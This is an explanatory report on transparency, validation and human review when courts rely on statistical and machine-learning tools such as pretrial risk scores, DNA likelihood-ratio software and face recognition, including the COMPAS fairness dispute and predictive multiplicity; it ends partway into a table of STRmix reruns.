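# Transparency, accountability and human review when courts and forensic experts rely on machine-learning systems

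## What tools do courts and forensic experts use, and what do they report?

Courts, forensic laboratories and police forces use statistical and machine-learning programs to score defendants, interpret DNA, search for faces and fingerprints, sift seized devices and draft documents. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a program's internal settings to fit many past examples, so nobody writes the final rules by hand. Other programs apply a statistical model that scientists specified in advance. Here, "tool" means either kind of program when a court, an expert or a police officer relies on its output. The legal arguments over these tools concern transparency (who may see how the tool works), accountability (who answers for a wrong result) and human review (whether someone with the power to reject an output has checked it).

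| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score for bail, sentencing or parole | Age, charges, criminal record | A number or band | Judge or parole board | Usually fixed weights that people set after studying past cases |
| Probabilistic genotyping | DNA profile of a mixed sample and of a suspect | A likelihood ratio | DNA analyst, then judge and jury | A statistical model that people wrote |
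| Face recognition search | A face from a camera or phone | A list of similar faces | Trained operator, then investigator | Learned from example faces |
| Automated fingerprint search | A mark from a crime scene | A list of similar prints | Fingerprint examiner | Written rules in older systems, more learning in newer ones |
| Digital-evidence sifting | Files and messages from seized devices | Flagged or ranked items | Investigator, then lawyers | Both kinds |
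| Generative assistant | A recording, documents or an instruction | Draft text | The officer, expert or judge who signs it | Learned from very large bodies of text |

The label "AI" can obscure the distinction in the last column. Many of the disputes that shaped this field began with methods that people designed, including DNA programs and COMPAS, the commercial risk score at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. A full written account of how such a tool works exists, and the dispute is over who may read it. There is no such account for a neural network that has learned from millions of faces. Its engineers could publish every number inside it and still struggle to explain why it rated two photographs as similar.

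That difference does not settle how much checking a tool needs. In a response to a UK Ministry of Justice consultation, *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) propose three tiers of software evidence: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. They would match the legal scrutiny to a technology's complexity, transparency and regulatory oversight. By those criteria, a hand-coded DNA program arguably belongs near the top, with the trained networks.

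### Risk scores and the statistics for judging them

A risk score is a number or band that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court, such as 5 out of 6 for missing court. Courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the US philanthropy Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 past cases, in bail decisions. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the guide from the project that supports the tool, lists nine factors, all drawn from the person's age, current charge and record. Four determine the score for missing court: a charge already pending at the time of arrest, any prior conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, and a missed court date more than two years ago. Each factor carries points, and the total is converted to a score from 1 to 6. Seven factors determine a similar score for a new arrest, and five determine the "violence flag", a yes-or-no result for violent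 arrest.

Each locality writes its own matrix, a policy that matches scores to release conditions, so two people with the same score can face different conditions in different counties. A program called the *PSA Scoring App* adds up the points, applies the local matrix and prepares the report. The judge then decides the conditions of release.

Four US states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) have adopted the PSA statewide, and the list in APPR's *Implementing the PSA* includes counties that started as late as 2026. Other jurisdictions have used competing instruments or written their own. Sentencing judges and parole boards see similar scores, though these usually concern reoffending over years rather than the months before a trial.

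Validation means testing a tool on cases whose true answer is already known, to see whether its scores deserve any weight. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico, where 12 of 13 districts now use it. Across the whole group, 24% missed court, 20% had a new arrest or charge, and about 6% had a violent one. These are base rates, which measure how often an event happens in a group regardless of score.

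Court appearance fell as the score rose. The share of defendants who came to court was 90.0% at a score of 1, 83.2% at 2, 72.8% at 3, 63.3% at 4, 50.0% at 5 and 48.5% at 6. The rates for scores of 5 and 6 were therefore almost the same, and nearly half of defendants with the worst score came to court.

Calibration is a separate property. A tool is calibrated if, among cases given the same probability, the event occurs about that often. If it gives a hundred people a 10% chance of missing court, about ten of them should miss it. The PSA produces bands, not percentages, so calibration becomes relevant once someone attaches a percentage to a band, and location then matters. Overall appearance rates were 65.0% in New Mexico's First District and 78.9% in its Thirteenth. Part of that gap reflects higher average scores in the First District, but a judge would still want local figures before using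 a percentage from elsewhere.

The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that a tool wrongly marks as positive. For the violence flag, the actual negatives are the roughly 10,250 cases with no new violent arrest or charge. The tool flagged about 1,210 of these, a false positive rate of 12%. These false positives made up 87% of the 1,388 flagged cases. The second percentage is much higher because new violent arrests and charges were rare, so a small error rate among the many cases without one produced far more false flags than true ones. The flag also missed about seven in ten of the cases that did involve a new violent arrest or charge.

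Researchers often summarize all this with one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who failed had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Severson and colleagues report 0.713 for missed court, 0.678 for new criminal activity and 0.584 for violence, which they class as poor.

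Their study also shows how much validation depends on record-keeping. They started with 53,268 cases and kept a fifth of them, after dropping cases with incomplete outcomes and whole districts with unreliable jail records, some of which were handwritten or badly scanned. Race or ethnicity was missing for 64.6% of the cases they kept, so they could not use the New Mexico records to test APPR's claim that the PSA predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups.

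### A DNA result, from swab to courtroom

Probabilistic genotyping software computes likelihood ratios for DNA samples, mainly mixtures from several people. An example is a swab from a knife handle that three people may have touched. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes what happens after police take such a swab.

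The laboratory copies selected stretches of the DNA and runs the copies through an instrument that separates them by length and produces a chart of peaks. A peak's position shows which variant of a stretch (an allele) is present, and its height shows roughly how much of it there is. Some peaks are artefacts. Copying sometimes slips and leaves "stutter", a small peak usually one repeat away from a real one. Stutter can look exactly like a true allele from a person who left very little DNA. When the sample is tiny, real alleles can also drop out of the chart and stray ones can drop in, so two runs of the same sample may give different charts.

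Next an analyst decides where to set the threshold between signal and noise, which peaks to treat as artefacts, and how many people contributed. Older "binary" methods treated each possible genotype (the pair of alleles that one person carries) as either present or absent, so they handled missing alleles poorly. Probabilistic genotyping instead gives each possible combination of genotypes a weight. The simpler programs use only the presence or absence of alleles and the probabilities of drop-out and drop-in. "Continuous" programs such as STRmix, TrueAllele and EuroForMix also model peak heights and stutter. STRmix generates hundreds of thousands of profiles and calculates how closely each resembles the observed mixture. In *Software Has Proven Highly Effective in Resolving Complex Mixed DNA Profiles*, STRmix's developers report that one hundred US laboratories now use it and that it has produced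 results in more than 700,000 criminal cases worldwide.

The program's output is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is under one stated hypothesis than under another. In symbols,

LR = Pr(E | H₁, I) / Pr(E | H₂, I)

Here E is the DNA findings and I is the background information and assumptions. H₁ might be that the suspect and two unknown people contributed DNA, and H₂ that three unknown people did. A ratio above 1 favours H₁, and a ratio below 1 favours H₂. If the ratio is one million, the analyst can correctly report that the findings are a million times more likely if the suspect contributed than if he did not, under those two hypotheses. It is wrong to report that the suspect is a million times more likely than anyone else to be the source. That statement confuses the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given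 the evidence. Butler and colleagues use the standard example that almost all cows have four legs, but many four-legged animals are not cows.

The size of the error depends on what the jury believed beforehand. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect handled the knife at 1 to 10,000, a ratio of one million raises them to 100 to 1. If the odds start at 1 to one million, the same ratio only makes them even. The odds that the suspect contributed DNA are also not the odds of guilt, because DNA can reach an object in ways unrelated to the crime.

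Written reports often describe the strength of the likelihood ratio in words as well as giving the number. On the scale that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2018, ratios from 2 to below 100 give "limited" support, up to 10,000 "moderate", up to one million "strong", and above that "very strong". These cut-offs are conventions. The analyst may then testify, the judge decides whether the jury may hear the evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

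The likelihood ratio depends on more human choices than its precision suggests. The program's designers chose the model. The analyst chose the threshold, the number of contributors and the two hypotheses, and the laboratory chose the population database that supplies the allele frequencies. Changing any of these can change the ratio. For this reason, forensic scientists often speak of "assigning" a likelihood ratio rather than "calculating" one, and Butler and colleagues treat the result as an expert's opinion, not a measurement of a physical quantity.

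### Searching, sifting and drafting

A face recognition search produces a list of candidates without a likelihood ratio. In the UK, police compare an image from a security camera, phone, dashcam or social media account with photographs of people in custody, and the system lists the most similar faces. According to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, a specially trained operator then compares the results by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who considers it with the rest of the evidence. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, an assessment of the search algorithm, reports that the national database holds about 19 million custody images. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports over 16.5 million facial records. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales also used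 live face recognition.

UK law enforcement bodies now request more than 300,000 after-the-event facial recognition searches a year, according to a national inspection reported in Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Two forces made over 25,000 requests each in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. The inspectorate's own report, HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they must corroborate a potential match through further enquiries.

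Automated fingerprint searches work in much the same way as face searches. The software encodes the pattern of ridges in a mark from a crime scene, compares it with stored prints and returns the closest ones. An examiner then compares the mark with each candidate and reports a conclusion, usually in words. The similarity score used to rank the candidates, like the score in a face search, is not the probability that the mark and the print come from the same person.

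Investigators use software to search digital evidence because a phone can hold far more messages and pictures than they could read. Some programs compute a short code from each file and look it up in a list of codes for known illegal images, which is a fixed rule that anyone can repeat. Others use a trained classifier to flag pictures that may show weapons or drugs, or to rank messages by likely relevance. Investigators open and judge the flagged items, so they usually notice false alarms. However, an item that the software misses may go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to open it, and that item may be the one that helps the defence.

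Generative assistants produce prose with no score or error rate. Lawal and colleagues describe police using them for witness statements and crime reports, and using other software to transcribe body-worn camera footage. Experts and judges use similar assistants to summarise documents and prepare drafts, and their errors have already appeared in court orders. Once an officer has signed a statement, a reader may not be able to tell which sentences came from memory and which from the program. Lawal and colleagues would require any such document to include a statement that an algorithmic system helped produce it.

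### Why outsiders cannot see in, and what they ask for

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: the owner keeps the program secret, the model is too complex to follow, or the reader lacks the training to understand it. Each needs a different remedy. A court order can end secrecy, but it will not make a large neural network understandable, and neither an order nor a simpler model will help a judge who misreads the result.

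The PSA is simple, and its factors and points are public, so anyone can check the addition. A judge without training may still think a score of 6 means that a defendant will miss court, although 48.5% of defendants with that score in the New Mexico study appeared. Scientists have published many of the statistical models used in probabilistic genotyping, but some companies have restricted access to the source code, the program text that people write and can read. A defence lawyer who obtains the code also needs someone who understands both statistics and genetics. Face recognition can be opaque in all three ways, because the network is too intricate to follow, the vendor may keep it private, and some investigators misunderstand what a match is.

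People who object to a tool's opacity may be asking for any of four things. Disclosure means handing over material such as source code, validation studies, error reports, update records and logs of what the system did. Explanation means an account of how the tool arrived at a particular output. Contestability means that an affected person can, in practice, challenge an output and have it changed. Human review means that a person with the power to reject the output re-examines it.

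A person can have one of these without the others. A defendant with a PSA score has the disclosure and can work out the explanation by hand. If the record wrongly shows a missed court date, he can ask for a correction and the score will fall, but if he thinks missed dates count for too much, the published points give him no grounds for challenging that weight. In a UK face search, the operator and the investigating officer both review the match, normally before the suspect could know about the search, so human review happens before he can contest anything. Disclosure may also change little for someone who cannot use it. Lawal and colleagues list the barriers to challenging complex software as lack of access to code and logs, lack of expertise, and the cost of hiring experts, and a disclosure order removes only the first.

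## Why can a tool be accurate on average and uncertain about one person?

Even with the code, the logs and a paid expert, a defendant may be unable to show whether the result in his own case is right, because validation studies count errors over many cases and the court has to decide only his. The four examples below are invented, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Four illustrations

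Suppose a risk tool assigns a 60% probability of reoffending to everyone in its high-risk band. If the band contains 1,000 people and 600 of them reoffend, the tool is perfectly calibrated for that band. But all 1,000 people have the same score, so the score can't show which 400 will not reoffend. Distinguishing them would require further information about the people. A judge who detains everyone in the band also detains those 400.

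Suppose two models make yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people. Each is correct for 700, but they give opposite answers for 200. One model must be right in each of those 200 cases, and since their totals are equal, each is right in 100. Both are right about another 600 people, and both are wrong about the remaining 200. A validation study would find the models equally accurate, but for 200 people the prediction depends on which model the agency chose.

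Suppose police compare an image with 10 million photographs, using face recognition software that wrongly declares a match once in every million comparisons between different people. If the person they want is not in the database, the search still returns about 10 candidates, all of them wrong. If he is there and the software finds him, he is one of about 11. A stricter threshold that allowed one false match in 100 million comparisons would cut the expected number of false candidates to 0.1, but the software would also miss more true matches. Some systems always return a fixed number of the most similar faces, so a search for someone who is not in the database produces a full list of the wrong people. Police have arrested innocent people after face recognition searches.

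In the DNA example, the odds that a suspect contributed to a sample start at 1 to 100,000. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Roughly speaking, evidence that would fit one unrelated person in 10,000 would fit the true source and about 10 of the 100,000 other possible sources equally well. Starting odds that low are realistic when police find a suspect by searching a database and have no other evidence against him.

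The risk examples leave doubt because people with the same recorded facts later behave differently. The face and DNA examples leave doubt because a coincidental match, though rare for any one person, becomes more likely when there are very many possible people.

### Which group does a person belong to?

The 60% in the first example is the rate for a group, and a different tool could have grouped people differently. Suppose a more detailed tool splits the same 1,000 people into two halves, and 80% of one half and 40% of the other reoffend. The total is still 600 people, and both tools are calibrated. A man in the lower half now has a stated risk of 40% instead of 60%, although nothing about him has changed. This is called the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups, each group has its own rate, and the rates alone do not determine which group to use.

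Prison records from Catalonia show how much a person's estimated risk can depend on the group chosen for comparison. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Overall, 39% counted as recidivists, meaning they entered prison under a new sentence within five years. The rate was 50% for people under 30, 38% for men and 37% for Spanish nationals, and a 28-year-old Spanish man belongs to all three groups.

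Each characteristic added to a comparison group makes it fit a defendant more closely but leaves fewer past cases to count. A group that matched him in every respect would contain only him, with no past cases at all. A tool's designers therefore have to decide which facts to use and which to ignore, and the defendant may reasonably argue that they ignored something important about him.

Lawyers know a version of this problem as reasoning from group to individual, or "G2i". The label comes from *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014). The paper distinguishes framework evidence, which describes a general finding, from diagnostic evidence, which applies the finding to the person in the case. In its example, a patient with breast cancer sues a doctor who did not recommend a mammogram. One expert gives framework evidence, testifying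 that, according to research, the best age for a first mammogram is between 40 and 50. Another gives diagnostic evidence, testifying that this patient, given her history, should have been told to have one at 35.

A validation study can directly support a general finding, or framework evidence, such as "60% of people in this risk-score band reoffended." Applying that finding to one person, as in "This man is likely to reoffend," is diagnostic and also requires a reason to think that he resembles the people in the study in the ways that matter. Faigman and colleagues found that courts sometimes limit experts to the general finding, sometimes let them apply it to the case, and rarely explain the choice.

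The defendant in *Loomis* objected, among other things, that COMPAS relied on group data. On its own, that objection would count against all expert evidence because, as Faigman and colleagues point out, experts always apply what they know about a group to an individual, even when they rely on years of experience. A psychiatrist who has never used a risk score still judges a patient by comparison with earlier patients. The stronger challenge is that the group in the study does not resemble the defendant, or that the tool left out a fact that would change the result.

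### Can anyone state a margin of error for one person's risk?

In 2007, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke tried to work out how far off a group's rate might be as an estimate of one member's risk. Their paper, *Precision of Actuarial Risk Assessment Instruments*, began a long dispute among forensic psychologists and statisticians. One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. The VRAG's developers had followed 608 offenders. Of the 116 in the fifth category, 35% committed another violent act.

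For that category, Hart and his co-authors gave 95% confidence ranges of 27% to 44% for the group's rate and 3% to 91% for an individual member's risk. They concluded that such margins made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals. If they were right, the argument would also undermine much of medical prognosis and insurance.

Both ranges come from a standard formula for estimating a proportion, published by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927:

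[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of people observed, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.35 and n = 116, the formula gives the group range. Hart and his co-authors obtained the individual range by keeping p at 0.35 and setting n to 1.

R. Karl Hanson and Philip Howard replied in 2010 that individual confidence intervals do not inform decision-makers about the accuracy of a risk assessment. One reason applies if the interval is meant to cover the person's outcome, which is either reoffending or not reoffending. Unless the person's risk is very close to 0 or 100%, any range that covers the outcome 95% of the time has to include both possibilities, whether the instrument is good or bad.

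Imrey and Dawid (2015) gave the fullest statistical rebuttal in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. They point out that one person either reoffends or doesn't, so the individual range rests on an impossible observation, a 35% reoffending rate in a sample of one. The formula is also an approximation that fails for very small samples. With n = 1 and a true risk of 20%, the supposed 95% range contains the true risk only 80% of the time. Most importantly, the formula still estimates the group's rate when n is reduced, only with less data.

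They also argue that no formula could have worked. In one hypothetical population, every person has a 60% risk of reoffending. In another, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the other 40% never will. For two people drawn at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.36, that exactly one does is 0.48, and that neither does is 0.16. The probabilities match for samples of any size. A study that records one outcome per person therefore cannot show whether individual risks are all alike or completely different.

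Repeated observations could show whether people's outcomes are fixed or each person has a 60% risk. Over five comparable periods, people with fixed outcomes would have the same result every time, while people with a 60% risk would usually have a mixture. This method works for migraines or epileptic seizures. Imrey and Dawid mention one project that interviewed 132 mentally ill people every week about violence and other events, but no court has data like that on a defendant.

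Imrey and Dawid have much the better mathematical case, but their conclusion does not give courts a precise figure for an individual. They distinguish an "individualized" risk, which is the rate among people with the same score, from a truly individual risk. The margin of error for the group rate shrinks as researchers collect more cases, but no one could calculate a margin of error for the individual risk from such data. An expert can defend the statement that the rate for this category probably lies between 27% and 44%, but giving a range for the defendant's own risk, however wide, goes beyond the data.

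Hart, Cooke and Michie also argued that the group ranges overlapped so much that the VRAG's nine categories amounted to three. Imrey and Dawid accept that the ranges overlap, but they could distinguish five categories by using the upward trend across all nine. Cooke and Michie also objected that an assessor might score the same person differently on another occasion. Imrey and Dawid answer that the validation data already include such inconsistency, so the measured performance reflects it. That answer holds only if assessors in the field are about as consistent as those in the study.

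A group rate can still be useful. Imrey and Dawid observe that if someone had a 50% risk of attempting murder within a week, the authorities would consider protective action even though nobody could predict the outcome. They take no position on whether courts should use risk scores.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Even with the group and the data fixed, developers can usually build many models that perform about equally well but give different predictions for the same people. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured it in eight US datasets on rearrest and missed court dates, but did not test any commercial tool. For each dataset, they found the most accurate linear model, a weighted sum of facts such as age and prior convictions, and then searched for other models whose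 error rate was at most one percentage point higher.

The researchers used two measures. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one rival model reverses the best model's prediction. To compute it, the researchers fitted, for each person, the most accurate model that reversed that person's prediction, then checked whether it was within one point of the best. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if an agency replaced the best model with a single rival.

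In the news organisation ProPublica's rearrest data on people scored by COMPAS, 44% of people would receive a different prediction from at least one similarly accurate model (ambiguity). Switching to a single such model could change up to 17% of predictions (discrepancy). Across all eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For one person in the COMPAS data, a rival model reversed the best model's prediction of rearrest, although both had an error rate of 33.4% on cases kept back for testing. The two models gave noticeably different weights to youth and to a juvenile record.

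Models with similar accuracy can disagree about more people when their error rates are high. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy, the largest share of people on whom a competing model disagrees with the best one, cannot exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the permitted difference in error rates. Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could therefore disagree about as many as 60%, if they never made a mistake about the same person.

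Ambiguity counts a person if even one model gives them a different prediction. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured disagreement without searching for models that disagree. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each of 101 random resamples of the COMPAS training data. They then calculated "self-consistency", the chance that two of these models give a person the same prediction. It ranges from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. A value of 0.7 corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 18.

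Self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half the people in the test data and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter. For that quarter, the prediction depended on which past defendants happened to be in the training sample. Predictions with high self-consistency can still be wrong, since all the models can make the same mistake.

Singh and Castillo's study of Catalonia found less disagreement. They built 78 simple scoring models for RisCanvi, the risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models made the same prediction for 91% of people, even though the models weighted the factors quite differently. Most of the disagreement concerned people near the cut-off between the two predictions. The researchers suggest that agreement was high partly because they required each factor to push the risk in only one direction and error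 rates to be similar across demographic groups.

The 91% figure makes the contrast with the US results look larger than it is. At least one of the 78 models gave a different result from the rest for about 30% of people, which is within the range Marx and colleagues found for ambiguity. The search also kept only some of the possible models, so a complete search could find more disagreement. Still, if the disagreement is concentrated near the cut-off, court officials can identify in advance many of the people whose results deserve a closer look.

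Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the person at risk of punishment. Compared with using one of their simple models alone, this cut the false positive rate in the 2019 group from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of recidivists the tool missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. The rule removes the arbitrariness by shifting some of the harm from errors from prisoners to the public, and statistics cannot settle whether that is right.

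The results also show why a single accuracy figure is a poor guide. The version of RisCanvi now in use was correct for 71.5% of the 2019 group, slightly more than the lowest-score rule. But only 29% of that group were recidivists, so predicting that nobody would return to prison would have been correct about 71% of the time. The current version missed 84% of those who did return.

Models that make the same yes-or-no predictions can still disagree about how much risk a person poses. In a constructed example, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) presents two models that make identical yes-or-no predictions for 400 cases. One gives a particular case a risk of 9.3% and the other gives it 40.0%. A judge who saw only "low risk" would not notice this difference, and might well decide differently after seeing the percentages.

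The evidence on who is most affected by this uncertainty is mixed. In the COMPAS data on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. Other researchers have also found that minority groups are more affected, according to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), a paper on ways to reconcile such models. However, Cooper and colleagues found almost identical self-consistency across racial groups in COMPAS data. The Marx and Cooper studies used different kinds of model and measures, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule.

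A developer can look for disagreement between models without special software. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend retraining a model several times and telling the body that uses it which people receive conflicting predictions. They argue that the EU's AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as overall, but no case law yet supports this interpretation. Quick checks can also understate the disagreement. When Marx and colleagues compared 1,100 models produced by ordinary software, they found an ambiguity of 10%, while their exhaustive search found 44% in the same data.

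### Why both sides could be right about COMPAS

The best-known dispute about COMPAS concerns racial groups, and it arose because the two sides calculated error rates over different sets of people. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica compared defendants' scores from Broward County, Florida, with records of what they did over the next two years. The false positive rate, meaning the share of defendants who did not reoffend but had received a medium or high score, was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants.

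Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a score meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Of those with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both calculations were correct, but ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had been marked as risky, while Northpointe counted how many of the people marked as risky reoffended.

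An invented example shows why the two measures diverge. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people reoffend in group A and 300 in group B. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A it flags 500 people, of whom 300 reoffend and 200 do not. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In group B it flags 300 people, of whom 180 reoffend and 120 do not. Those 120 are 17% of the 700 people who do not reoffend. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

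The general relationship is

false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

where b is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If b differs between two groups, then v, s and the false positive rate cannot all be equal. In the example, the designer could bring group A's false positive rate down to 17% and keep the meaning of a flag the same, but the tool would then catch only 26% of the reoffenders in group A against 60% in group B.

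In ProPublica's data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some measure of the tool's accuracy had to differ between the two groups. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved general versions of this result. The main exceptions are groups that reoffend at equal rates and tools that predict perfectly, both of which are rare in court.

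Some gaps in error rates can be avoided despite the theorem. In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo searched among models of similar accuracy and found some whose error rates differed by no more than about five percentage points between any two of the groups they compared. Because those groups reoffended at different rates, a flag from such a model must correspond to a slightly different chance of reoffending in each group. Someone must decide which kind of equality matters more for the decision at hand. Singh and Castillo also note that COMPAS measures reoffending by rearrest and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups, so part of a recorded difference in reoffending may be a difference in policing.

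Equality between groups does not protect a particular defendant either. Cooper and colleagues' 101 models had fairly small average gaps in error rates between racial groups, yet they split almost evenly over nearly a quarter of the people in the test data.

### Do published DNA tests cover the sample in the case?

For DNA mixtures, the corresponding question is whether a laboratory has tested its method on samples like the one in dispute. Butler and colleagues set out to assess the reliability of mixture interpretation using publicly available data. Their June 2021 draft drew 63 sets of comments covering almost 450 pages, according to NIST (2024). Courts and experts should cite the conclusions in the final version, from December 2024.

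It concludes that public validation data are not detailed enough for an outsider to assess how reliable mixture interpretation is, including interpretation with probabilistic genotyping software. The missing details include laboratory protocols and test conditions. Journal articles also do not always include enough supporting data for others to check their claims.

DNA mixtures vary greatly in difficulty, depending on the number of contributors, the proportions in which they contributed, the alleles they share, and the amount and quality of the DNA. A laboratory might do very well on two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA and still have no relevant record for a knife handle on which a third person left a trace. Butler and colleagues therefore reject applying a general statement about reliability to a particular case. They say that anyone assessing a result needs validation data from known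 samples of similar complexity.

Analysts' own test results may not show how reliable they are in a particular case. Current proficiency tests mainly use DNA from one person or simple two-person mixtures with large amounts of DNA, while casework often involves more contributors and much less DNA. Over two decades, studies that sent the same mixtures to several laboratories found that their results could differ widely.

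Scientists who prepare a test sample know who contributed to it, so they can check whether the software tends to give true contributors higher likelihood ratios than other people. But they cannot check whether a particular ratio is correct, because it rests on human choices and has no single correct value. For that reason, Butler and colleagues concluded after the public comments that they could not give an overall assessment of how reliable likelihood ratios are across forensic casework, even with more detailed public data.

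None of this shows that the software is unreliable. The review describes probabilistic genotyping as the best available tool for assessing who contributed to a mixture, provided validation on samples of similar complexity supports its use in the case.

Several laboratories told the NIST reviewers that accreditation bodies had already examined their validation studies, and invited the reviewers to inspect the studies privately. The reviewers declined, reasoning that the public would then just have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. They encouraged two US forensic standards groups to set minimum requirements and common formats for validation data, and to recommend that laboratories publish the data. Until laboratories publish it, a defence expert who wants to compare the sample in a case with similar test samples will usually have to ask the laboratory for its records.

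## What must a human specialist be able to re-examine?

A second expert needs other records besides validation data. A DNA result or a face match comes from a series of steps that starts with an object or a recording, and a mistake in any step can change the outcome. The table lists these steps in order.

| Layer | Record that must exist | Check a second expert can make | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
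| Physical item and custody | Photographs, seals, dates, names of everyone who handled it | Trace the item from scene to laboratory and retest what is left | Contamination, a mix-up, DNA that arrived after the crime |
| Input data and editing | Raw instrument file, edited file, reason for each edit | Repeat the editing from the raw file | An artefact kept as real, or a real peak deleted |
| Operator's settings | Threshold, number of contributors, hypotheses and population database, with reasons | Rerun with other defensible settings | A result that depends on one doubtful choice |
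| Program version | Exact version number and the developer's list of known faults | Compare the two and rerun in a corrected version | A coding fault |
| The run | Log of every run, random seed, diagnostics | Repeat with the same seed, then with new ones | An unstable result, or one favourable run picked from several |
| Validation | Test results for each sample, and the limits the laboratory set | Look for test samples like the one in the case | Use on material that nobody tested |
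| Wording of the report | The report and every figure behind it | Compare the words with the figures | Overstatement or omission |

A federal drug case in California shows how much these records matter, because people from the teams behind both DNA-analysis programs in the case later reanalysed the DNA from a plastic bag. The defendant had asked for the bag to be tested. STRmix and TrueAllele both supported the conclusion that he had not contributed DNA, but to very different degrees. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) reports that, in the STRmix analysis, the findings were 24 times more probable if he had not contributed than if he had. The TrueAllele figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. On the US Department of Justice's verbal scale, read in reverse, the STRmix result is "limited" support and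 the TrueAllele result is "very strong" support.

Thompson advised the prosecution, which asked the judge to exclude the DNA evidence. The judge held a hearing but gave no ruling. The prosecutor later dropped the more serious charge, and the case ended in a plea agreement.

### The bag and the peaks

*Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2023), a reply from the STRmix side, reports doubts about how people had stored and handled the bag. Even a firm answer about whose DNA was on it would therefore have revealed little about who had handled the drugs. Software cannot fix this, because a likelihood ratio of this kind contains no information about how or when the DNA got there. Butler and colleagues point out that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can produce very similar ratios. They also recommend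 that laboratories keep DNA profiles of police and laboratory staff, so that an analyst can check whether an unexplained contributor is one of them.

A specialist also needs the raw file from the instrument, because a printed chart leaves out the lowest peaks. The published data for the bag included peaks only down to a height of 25 relative fluorescence units (rfu). Kalafut and colleagues needed the raw file to look below that height for signs of a third person, and they found none.

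The edited file matters too, because analysts try to remove artefacts before they run the program. Kalafut and colleagues write that the largest input error they have seen with STRmix came from an artefact left in the file. An expert who has both files can repeat the editing and compare the results.

### Threshold, contributors and hypotheses

The laboratory had set its threshold at 40 rfu when it validated the instrument, so STRmix received only the peaks above that height. TrueAllele does not need such a threshold. *Commentary on: Thompson WC* (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2024) is a reply from TrueAllele's developer and two other scientists. They counted 24 peaks in the STRmix input and 210 in TrueAllele's, then ran STRmix on the same data at ten thresholds. Kalafut and colleagues also made their own runs, two of them with a third contributor. In the table, a larger ratio means stronger support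 for the conclusion that the man did not contribute.

| STRmix run by | Threshold (rfu) | Contributors assumed | Ratio in favour of non-contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
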